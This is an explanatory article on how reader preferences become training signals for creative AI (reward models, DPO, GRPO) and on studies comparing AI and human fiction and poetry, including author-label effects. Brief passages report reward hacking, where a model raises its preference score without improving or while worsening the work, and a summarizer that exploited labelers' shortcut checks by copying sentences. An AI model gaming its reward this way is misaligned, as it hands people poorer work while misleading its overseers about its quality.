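# Training AI on writing quality, creativity and aesthetic judgment

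## How judgments of creative work become a training signal

Developers of language and image models train them partly on people's judgments of which story, poem or picture is better. They convert these judgments into a numerical score and adjust the model to produce high-scoring works more often. Developers use the same methods to train chatbots to answer questions and summarize articles. Creative work is a harder case because a story has no correct answer to check it against, and because readers' responses may be part of what makes it good.

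One prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts, asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In one reply, a woman parts velvet curtains, sings to an echoing hall and bows to thunderous applause, but her microphone turns out to be a shampoo bottle, and she washes her hair. In another, God and Satan fight for years until Satan wins for good and smears God's blood over the white walls of an asylum room. Readers gave the shampoo story more upvotes, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) labels it "chosen" and the other story "rejected". The dataset has about 46,000 such pairs built from the forum.

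That record is a preference pair, which consists of two works written for the same prompt and a label showing which one readers preferred. Here the label pools many people's votes, while in other datasets it records one person's choice. Developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people compare works more consistently than they score them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that labelers struggled to make fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training as those scores.

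### From a choice to a score

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush's name, followed by unrelated dates and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of the difference comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example texts piece by piece.

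Examples to imitate show a model what to write, but not which of two decent stories is better. Preference optimization, the general name for training that makes preferred outputs more likely, supplies that information. Lambert explains that this training adjusts whole responses and uses the rejected ones as negative feedback.

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one of its early uses on a language model, Ziegler and colleagues showed paid labelers an excerpt from a book with four short continuations and asked them to choose the most vividly descriptive. They trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices, then tested it on 1,024 further excerpts. A majority of three labelers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's 86% of the time. For one scene, the original model wrote "There were no signs of anyone", and the trained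 model wrote "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight."

RLHF needs a score for texts that nobody has read yet, and a reward model provides it. This is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers train it on preference pairs so that the preferred work gets the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

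P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two works. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the shampoo story scores 1 point above the asylum story, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. A 2-point lead raises the chance to 88%, and a 3-point lead to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the actual choice. It is about 0.31 when the chosen story leads by 1 point and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

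The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own, and adding 10 points to every story for a prompt would not change any prediction. The formula also gives each work a single score for all readers, so a prediction of 73% could mean either that 73 in 100 readers firmly prefer the shampoo story or that every reader wavers but leans toward it.

### From a score to a changed model

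Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over everything it might write. The policy writes a story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the stories that score well. With no restraint, this can end in incoherent text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The policy π is trained to maximize

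average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

for a prompt x and a story y, with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The best policy is thus the reference model with every possible story reweighted by its score. The reason is short. With some algebra, the quantity to maximize becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

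Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the shampoo story and the asylum story, and the shampoo story scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the shampoo story about 2.7 (e¹) times as often as the asylum story, matching the ratio in which readers preferred it (73 to 27). With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) to 1, so a modest majority preference becomes near certainty. With β at 10, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, so the model barely changes.

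The reference model's tendencies also persist. A story to which it gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. If it makes one story 1,000 times less likely than another, the less likely story must score nearly 7β points higher for the two to become equally likely.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It preserves variety, keeps the policy writing the kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are valid, and, in their case, kept continuations coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. Training approaches the optimum but may not reach it, and their policies still fell well short after 2 million continuations.

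Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues built on this result, needs no separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward, which gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy can then train directly on the pairs, raising its probability of writing the chosen story relative to the rejected one.

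Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward but simplifies the reinforcement learning. The policy writes several outputs for one prompt, and each is judged against the group's average. If four stories score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training makes the last more likely and the first two less likely. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this avoids the need for a second large network to estimate the expected reward. The method still penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a variant to train a model to write short fiction, with 16 stories per prompt and a reward model from LitBench.

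### Work that no program can check

In mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. According to Baldo and colleagues, these verifiable rewards are now the standard and sustain much longer training than preference models do. Preference models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without improving the work, or while making it worse. Nobody can write such a program for fiction because, as Fein and colleagues point out, one prompt can inspire countless valid stories. Some developers instead use a rubric, a written list of criteria, but a rubric rewards only the qualities its writers thought to include.

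The central question in using judgments of creative work as a training signal is whether a reader's preference is evidence of quality or part of what quality is. A correct proof stays correct even if every reader dislikes it, but it is much less clear that a story could stay good if every suitable reader disliked it.

A reader's preference could be evidence of a work's quality or part of what makes up that quality. If it is evidence, it can be wrong, disagreement between readers is largely noise, and using more readers or better ones makes the label more accurate. If it is part of quality, readers' choices don't estimate some further fact. Developers then have to decide whose responses count, and averaging over readers who disagree loses some of the information about quality. Philosophical theories of taste divide over the same question.

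When Ziegler and colleagues applied their method to summaries, labelers' preferences turned out to be faulty evidence of quality. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and on Reddit posts labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the labelers' judgments did not match the quality they wanted the model to learn. They could tell because they had their own idea of a good summary, which did not depend on the labels.

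That independent idea is harder to find for fiction. Fein and colleagues concede that upvotes may reflect the time of posting, the author's reputation or humor. The time of posting looks like error on any view, but whether humor does depends on what the reader values. Someone who thinks a 50-word twist story exists to delight its readers will call the votes for the shampoo story right, while someone who thinks literary quality takes more than a good punchline will call them biased. The choice of readers also matters. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) noted reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and wrote that the labels reflect the consensus of those groups.

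### Creativity and agreement among judges

Researchers usually define creativity as novelty together with value, so neither a page of random words, which has no value, nor a competent retelling of a familiar tale, which isn't novel, qualifies. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that this definition is widely accepted but has been hard to turn into a numerical scoring rule. A preference pair does not separate novelty from value, since its label does not show whether readers liked the shampoo story for its surprise or its polish.

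Psychologists had to measure creativity without an answer key long before language models existed. In 1982 Teresa Amabile, who studied how social conditions affect creative work, published the consensual assessment technique, in which people make something, such as a collage or a haiku, and judges familiar with the field assess how creative it is. Existing pencil-and-paper tests didn't suit her experiments because they picked out differences between individuals, which she needed to minimize (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012, *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*).

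*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out rules that protect the judges' independence. Judges work alone, with no training or criteria from the researcher. They see the products in different random orders and rate them against one another rather than against the field's masterpieces. If the reliability of the ratings reaches about 0.70, each product's average rating is used as the measure of its creativity.

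That threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because the figure describes the panel as a whole and rises with the number of judges. Ten judges whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.2 reach 0.71 by the formula Amabile first used. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the technique, cites a study in which two panels rated more than 200 poems. One panel was 106 college students, who were general readers (people without professional or advanced training in writing), and the other was ten poets, who were expert readers. The students reached 0.94 and the poets 0.83, but the students' figure fell to 0.53 when adjusted to a panel of ten.

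The technique treats judgment as part of what creativity is, rather than only as evidence of it. Hennessey and colleagues hold that reliability here is validity by definition. If suitable judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, it "can and must be accepted as such". An experiment they describe makes this hard to accept in full. Hennessey asked undergraduates to rate collages by children and adults, and told some of the raters the artists' ages, either correctly or in reverse. Agreement was high in every group, but judges who had any age information rated the same collages as more creative than judges who had none. Judges can therefore agree with one another while all responding to something outside the work.

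Fein and colleagues nonetheless cite Amabile's work as a reason to expect that readers' choices hold a signal a model can learn. How strong that signal is depends on how far individual readers agree, and for this many studies use kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, a kappa of about 0.47. They agreed with their paid labelers on 38% of the choices about which continuation was most positive in tone, a kappa of about 0.17.

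Studies that compare AI writing with human writing often report an odds ratio (OR) instead. Odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. An even choice has odds of 1, so an OR measured against it equals the odds that readers choose the AI text over the human one. The OR is 3 if 75% of readers choose the AI text, 0.33 if 25% do, and 1 if they favor neither. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 1-point lead for the AI text corresponds to an OR of 2.7.

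## Expert and general readers' verdicts on AI fiction

In two 2024 studies, expert readers clearly preferred human fiction to AI fiction. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had experts score stories from the *New Yorker* and stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 on a 14-item test of creative writing. In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco and colleagues had experts compare GPT-4's writing with that of the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron.

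All of these AI stories came from prompting, in which researchers typed a request into a finished assistant and took what it wrote. The results could reflect a limit of language models, or only the style that developers train into assistants. It was also unclear whether readers without literary training would agree. A larger experiment has since addressed both questions.

### Imitating fifty authors

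*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether AI could match trained writers at imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The study compared AI with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing.

For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of one real passage. They had to write about the same events in the same style in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit, and were paid $75 for each excerpt they wrote. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same prompt. Because the summary supplied the events, the experiment mainly tests how well people and models turn a given story into prose.

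Readers then compared an AI excerpt with a human one, in random order and without knowing the source of either. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited online. Three expert readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 choices.

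A second paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), describes the same experiment. It reports 28 writers, the same numbers of pairs and the same ethics approval, but a smaller group of 131 general readers. It is useful for the reasons readers gave and for its results by model, but it is not an independent replication of the first paper.

When the AI excerpts came from prompting alone, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts on writing quality (OR 0.13), while general readers preferred the AI ones (OR 1.82). On style, MFA-trained readers also preferred the human excerpts (OR 0.16), and general readers had no clear preference (OR 1.06).

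These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure them against an even choice. They divided the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

so the published figure is the square of the plain odds. An OR of 0.13 corresponds to plain odds of 0.36, which means that MFA-trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. Anyone who took 0.13 for plain odds would put the figure at 12%. In the table below, the percentages for prompted text follow from this formula, and those for fine-tuned text are the paper's own estimates, which fit the formula closely.

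| Readers | AI text | Quality: OR | Quality: chose AI | Style: OR | Style: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The split over prompted text affects any model trained on such choices. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the prompted AI excerpts trail the human ones by about 1 point among MFA-trained readers and lead by about 0.3 points among general readers. A reward model trained on the first group's choices would push a policy away from this kind of prose, and one trained on the second group's choices would push it toward such prose. The lead among general readers is small, and those readers agreed with one another on quality barely more than chance (kappa 0.08, against 0.41 for the MFA-trained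 readers). Training can still magnify that lead. With the penalty β at 0.1, a lead of 0.3 points would make the optimal policy about 20 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring of two otherwise equally likely texts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a much larger test, a blind quiz that the *New York Times* ran in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared AI passages with human ones, and 54% preferred the AI. That is close to the 57% in the experiment, but the participants selected themselves, so the figure may not hold for readers in general.

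### Fine-tuning on an author's books

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers tested what happens when a model is trained on an author's complete works. They bought the e-books of 30 living authors from the list and split the text into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, using the descriptions as instructions and the author's passages as the correct responses, a method called instruction back-translation. They left out the passage that they would use in the test.

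The training was supervised fine-tuning and used no reader rankings or reward model. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for the same author.

The imitations of Han Kang clearly show the change in style. In them, a woman alone in a cold house gives birth to a baby who soon dies. In the prompted GPT-4o version, steam rises from a pot of water "like the last prayers of the desperate". The fine-tuned version has no such comparison at this point. The woman "filled the biggest rice bowl with water" and put it on the gas burner to boil.

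Both groups of readers favored the fine-tuned text, most clearly on style. MFA-trained readers chose the AI text 74% of the time on style and 58% on quality. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the quality figure, converted as before, runs from about 52% to 63%. The 58% is a large rise from 27%, but a slim lead over the human writers. General readers chose the AI text 80% of the time on style and 70% on quality.

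Readers chose the AI more than half the time on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count pools experts with general readers, who made up 21 of the 24 people judging each pair. The amount of training text made no visible difference, although Tony Tulathimutte had published only two books and Haruki Murakami supplied 22. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, not including the human editing that a publishable book would need.

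Besides training, the two halves also differed in the models and authors they included. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. The mix of models does not explain the reversal among MFA-trained readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that, by majority vote on each pair, prompted GPT-4o won 12% of its quality comparisons with these readers, and fine-tuning raised this about fivefold. General readers already liked prompted GPT-4o best of the three models, and fine-tuning made no significant difference to how often it won with them. Part of their apparent shift may therefore come from dropping the other two models.

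The researchers also regenerated any fine-tuned excerpt that left out required content or copied an author's wording, then used ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, typos and awkward or illogical phrasing. At least one human excerpt reached readers with a typo ("fanatasizing"). A publisher would correct human work too, so the comparison slightly favors the AI.

The AI never competed with the original authors because, Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain, readers might have recognized the original passages or found them online. The fine-tuned model therefore beat other writers' imitations of Han Kang, which is an easier test than beating Han Kang, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that MFA-trained writers may not be especially good mimics. These writers were not detached judges either, since they were assessing their colleagues' attempts at a task they had just done themselves. They might have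 favored human attempts or judged approaches unlike their own too harshly, and the study's design can't separate these effects from their taste. Finally, 450 words are too few to test plot, character development or structure.

### Clichés and the AI detector

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning worked because it removed the quirks that make AI prose recognizable. As evidence, they first report that Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written, flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (1 out of 30) and none of the human ones. Among MFA-trained readers, the odds of choosing an excerpt with a Pangram score of 1 were 6.3 times lower on style and about 7.5 times lower on quality than for one with a score of 0. General readers' preferences were much less strongly related to the score. After fine-tuning, the penalty for a high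 score largely disappeared.

This adds less than it seems to, because Pangram's score was almost a label for who had written the text. Most human excerpts scored 0 and most prompted AI excerpts scored 1. The penalty is therefore the experts' preference for human writing measured another way. The numbers match, since 1/6.3 is 0.16 and 1/7.5 is 0.13, the same as the two odds ratios for prompted text. After fine-tuning, only one AI excerpt still had a high score, which left little variation from which to estimate any penalty.

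The cliché analysis is more informative because it measures a feature of the prose itself. The researchers had a Claude model list the clichés in each excerpt. Two researchers then separately removed false alarms, and the count included only phrases that both had kept. The team used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third.

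In prompted text, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the MFA-trained readers' choices. Adding two other measures of style raised this to 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés was 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clichés seem to be part of what expert readers objected to, but about three-quarters of the link came from things the researchers did not measure. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, attributing the reversal to the removal of such quirks. A direct test would be to remove the clichés from a prompted excerpt, change nothing else, and see whether expert readers liked it more.

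### The reasons readers gave

Readers also had to explain each choice in a few sentences, with evidence from the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers tended to reward writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow, and often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. MFA-trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers. They discussed the narrator's voice and point of view, quoted particular images, and penalized repetition and overwriting.

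Readers applied these standards to versions of a scene from Tulathimutte's fiction in which a man named Kant emails everyone he knows to come out as gay, expects a catastrophe and receives mostly heart emojis. The prompted GPT-4o version compared Kant's following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and ended by explaining the anticlimax it had already described. All three MFA-trained readers preferred the human version, and two singled out the spaghetti comparison. The fine-tuned version was cruder and funnier, and likened the replies to a "turbocharged Like button". All three MFA-trained readers preferred it to the same human excerpt, and two praised its narrative voice. A general reader who saw the same pair found the fine-tuned version hard to grasp, had to reread it and preferred the human version's simpler language.

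Readers' preference for easy prose helped the prompted assistants, whose writing is usually smooth, but hurt a fine-tuned model that had learned a difficult author's voice, so it was not the same as a preference for AI. The instructions may have encouraged this standard. Readers judging quality saw on-screen instructions to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency described as natural and smooth writing.

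Another general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences, so the complaint is a poor judgment of how well the excerpt captured his style, but it is hard to dispute as a description of what the excerpt was like to read. Whether a developer should train on it depends on whether the label is supposed to record fidelity to the style or the reader's experience.

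Expert readers also had doubts about their own standards. A few weeks after the judging, the researchers interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which excerpts were AI-generated. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and having picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Another said that short pieces without context favor whatever seems smoother at first glance. Several were shaken, and one was "pretty horrified". However, they were reacting to an unrepresentative sample. Before the interview, each writer had received 15 pairs, all of which the AI had won. In ten, it had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had chosen it over a colleague's.

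Some of the writers responded that the value of writing lies in something other than the finished text. One described writing as a way of seeing or thinking, which is lost when AI replaces the process. If that is right, a blind comparison of two finished texts cannot measure everything that matters about writing, even with expert readers.

### AI-assisted work and literary prizes

Prize juries read complete stories and novels, so their decisions offer some evidence about longer work. These decisions are much harder to interpret than an experiment, because AI's contribution to a prize-winning text may range from a single invented word to a whole draft.

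The clearest example is the Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for fiction based on scientific ideas, which has accepted work by AI since its first edition in 2013. In its announcement of the 2026 winners, *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), the organizer, Nikkei, reported that 491 of 2,107 entries were partly created by AI, up from 93 of 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the Grand Prix winner.

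The announcement does not explain what they used it for. Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes for work that involved AI, gives an account of each:

- Shamizui's "Genome Tower", the Grand Prix winner, apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease.
- En Shijima's "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd." seems to have relied on AI much more. Shijima described the work as feeling more like "choosing" than "writing".
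- Rino Takinouchi's "Erinnerung" began with material from ChatGPT. Takinouchi corrected its confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added material about gene editing.

The Grand Prix is thus almost no evidence about AI prose. The other two awards are better evidence that a jury can admire a story with substantial machine involvement, but in both cases a person chose or rewrote the text. AI-assisted work made up 23% of all entries and 75% of the general division's winners, but that division had only four winners, too few for a reliable comparison. Science-fiction writers and critics screened the entries, but the final panel of six included a Nobel-winning biologist and an engineering professor as well as a nonfiction author, a manga artist and a novelist who also translates.

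According to Yu, Kamome Ashizawa, an earlier Hoshi winner, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. A hundred were mostly machine-generated, but the one that won an Excellence Award in 2022 was mostly Ashizawa's own writing. Ashizawa later drew up the award's rules for AI-assisted entries, as the founder's circle recalled when the prize ended. The closing notice, published on Nikkei's *第14回 日経「星新一賞」公式ウェブサイト* (2026) on November 30, 2026, attributes the decision to the award having largely fulfilled its original role and does not blame AI.

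AI played an equally small part in Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, in 2024. Kudan first guessed that ChatGPT was involved in about 5% of the book, then lowered her figure to about one page out of 143. She used the output for the replies of an AI character in the novel.

Two other winners in Yu's list contained far more machine writing. In 2023 the organizer of a science-fiction competition in Jiangsu, China, invited Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, to enter an AI-generated story. AI produced both the title and the prose, after 66 rounds of prompting. The organizer hid the experiment from the judges, who gave the story a second prize. This was close to a blind test, but an easy one to pass, since 18 stories shared second prize and 90 of about 200 entries won something.

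The other is a fantasy web novel that won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award from the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis in 2025. Its author said generative AI had produced a large majority of it. This case is more informative about longer fiction because both the judges and ordinary readers favored the book. AlphaPolis later canceled the print edition and the manga adaptation and changed its rules.

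The Jiangsu organizers have since given AI-assisted fiction a separate track. According to 紫牛新闻's *五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了* (2026), the track drew more than 100 valid entries in the 2026 contest and produced 53 winners. Entrants had to report how they had used AI, and compliance with the rules on AI made up 10 of the 100 points. The top story's writer worked out the central idea, plot, characters and emotions alone, then used AI to sift details of the fictional world and check the story's logic. An organizer described many of the stories generated with a single click as hollow, with flat characters. The judges knew that AI was involved and rejected weak stories that seemed wholly machine-written, so the awards don't show how AI prose would compare with human prose on equal terms.

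In some recent cases, nobody has established whether the winner used AI. Pangram flagged almost all of the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. Its author denied using AI and said the story drew on family experiences. The prize opened a review, and Yu records no final finding as of October 21, 2026.

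## AI poetry, and how knowing the author changes a rating

Poems suit blind experiments better than fiction does, because readers can judge a complete work in a minute or two. The best-known study is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five fairly short poems by each of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old, for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, regardless of quality.

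In one experiment, each participant saw five poems by a named poet mixed with five AI imitations and had to tell which were which. Participants did slightly worse than chance, according to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a critique by the computer scientist Davis (2024). They tended to mistake AI poems for human ones, and the five poems they were least likely to judge human-written were all by real poets, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia.

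In the other experiment, 696 new participants rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality and overall quality. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and a third nothing about who wrote them. On average, the third group rated the AI poems higher than the human-written ones.

### Easy poems and difficult ones

Porter and Machery think that people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses, they used the phrase "doesn't make sense" more often for the human poems than for the AI poems. An AI poem conveys its mood or theme at once, while a poem by Eliot may need more study than a casual reader has time for. This would also explain the wrong guesses, because participants expected to prefer human poetry and so assumed that the poems they enjoyed were human.

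Davis accepts this explanation but objects to what the title implies about the poems. The AI and human poems were easy to tell apart for anyone who knew what to look for. Apart from one that copied lines from the *Canterbury Tales*, nearly all the AI poems kept to a regular alternating beat, and 42 of the other 49 were in four-line stanzas, mostly with simple rhymes. Even the imitations of Whitman, who is famous for free verse, rhymed. One imitation of Ginsberg has the couplet "In smoky cafes, we sip and chat, / Lost in thought and deep combat". Davis's rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two common rhyme schemes. It classifies about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis wrote the rule after seeing these poems, but it also classifies 85% of the 702 poems in a standard anthology as human.

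About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not familiar at all with the poet they were assigned. Those who reported more experience guessed no better, but a sample with so few regular readers of poetry is a weak test of whether experience helps.

The choice of poems also put the human poets at a disadvantage. Davis notes that most of them did not write for a mass audience, and suggests that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which most people today cannot read comfortably. But the AI had a disadvantage too, because the experiment used ChatGPT's first five attempts without discarding the bad ones. The experiment is good evidence that casual readers prefer simple verse to difficult verse, but much weaker evidence that they prefer AI verse to human verse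 of similar difficulty.

General readers and poets already disagreed about poems before language models could write them. James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues compared the two groups in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), the study behind the reliability figures of 0.94 for 106 college students and 0.83 for ten poets that Cseh and Jeffries cite. The correlation between the students' average ratings and the poets' was only 0.22. Random error in the ratings explains little of this gap. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

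0.22 / √(0.94 × 0.83) ≈ 0.25

The students' average was stable, but it mostly measured something different from what the poets rated. A developer who recruited another thousand students would get a more precise estimate of students' taste without getting closer to the poets' taste.

Davis calls the real Whitman poem incomparably better than its imitation and thinks this is close to an objective truth, but also says that preferring the cheerful AI poem "may be perfectly reasonable". Both can be true if ratings of enjoyment and quality measure different things. But Porter and Machery asked about qualities such as beauty, profundity and overall quality, not enjoyment, and participants rated the AI poems higher.

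### The effect of a name

A century ago, the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without naming the poets. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, some students praised a sentimental ballad by an army chaplain, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell suspected that most of the students would have revered the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name on it.

Porter and Machery's other two groups test that suspicion, with "AI" or "human" in place of a famous name. Participants who believed AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than participants who believed people had, regardless of who had actually written them.

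In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) separated the effect of a story's text from the effect of its author label. They had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They told each participant who had written the story, sometimes falsely. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Labeling a story as human-written raised its ratings by about 3%. In follow-up experiments, about 900 people read both kinds of story and guessed the authors no better than chance. Participants who reported expertise with AI did better, unlike those who reported expertise in fiction.

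The label effect here is better supported than the text effect, because readers saw the same stories under both labels. The text comparison used only three stories of each kind, and adding readers cannot show whether those six are typical. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 200 stories by ChatGPT and students. Their 380 readers, who did not know the source, found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less transported by the AI stories. Sears and Weisberg's readers had found the AI stories more absorbing, so the AI stories' advantage may depend on which stories researchers choose.

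### Sixteen attempts to shift the penalty

The most extensive evidence on labels is in the online appendix to *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In each experiment, participants read the same texts under randomly assigned labels, so the groups differed only in the label they saw. The first used six ChatGPT poems about impermanence, regret and memory, and credited them either to ChatGPT or to "a poet". On a seven-point scale, the first-person poems averaged 4.86 for creativity when credited to a poet and 4.42 when credited to ChatGPT. The word "poet" may have raised the higher score, but the AI label still lowered ratings in later experiments, most of which named an ordinary participant in an earlier study as the human author.

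Disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, gives the difference as 0.24 standard deviations and reports a significant penalty in 14 of the 16 experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader who sees the human label has about a 57% chance of rating the text higher than a reader who sees the AI label. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers also favored prompted AI prose in 57% of blind choices. The two designs differ, but the comparison suggests a label can matter about as much to general readers as the prose itself.

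Raj and colleagues tried many ways to change the penalty. They compared poems with prose and swapped human characters for animals, aliens and robots. They asked some participants to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. Some participants first read an article about AI's emotional abilities. None of this made a consistent difference. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger, but the effect did not recur in two repetitions.

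Crediting a story to a person working with AI lowered its appeal about as much as crediting it to AI alone. In the last experiment, participants read five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Falsely attributing them to AI lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and falsely attributing them to a person working with AI lowered it by 0.390.

The researchers favor the explanation that the AI label lowers ratings by making writing seem less authentic, because perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. In their combined analysis, it accounted for about 89% of the penalty (0.292 of 0.327 points), and the remainder was not statistically significant. However, the same participants rated both the writing and its authenticity, so a low opinion of the text could have lowered both scores. Perceived effort could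 also explain the penalty. In an experiment with short prose pieces, the label was much more strongly correlated with how much effort participants thought the writing had taken (−0.39) than with its perceived authenticity (−0.16). Once the researchers controlled for effort, the label no longer lowered ratings.

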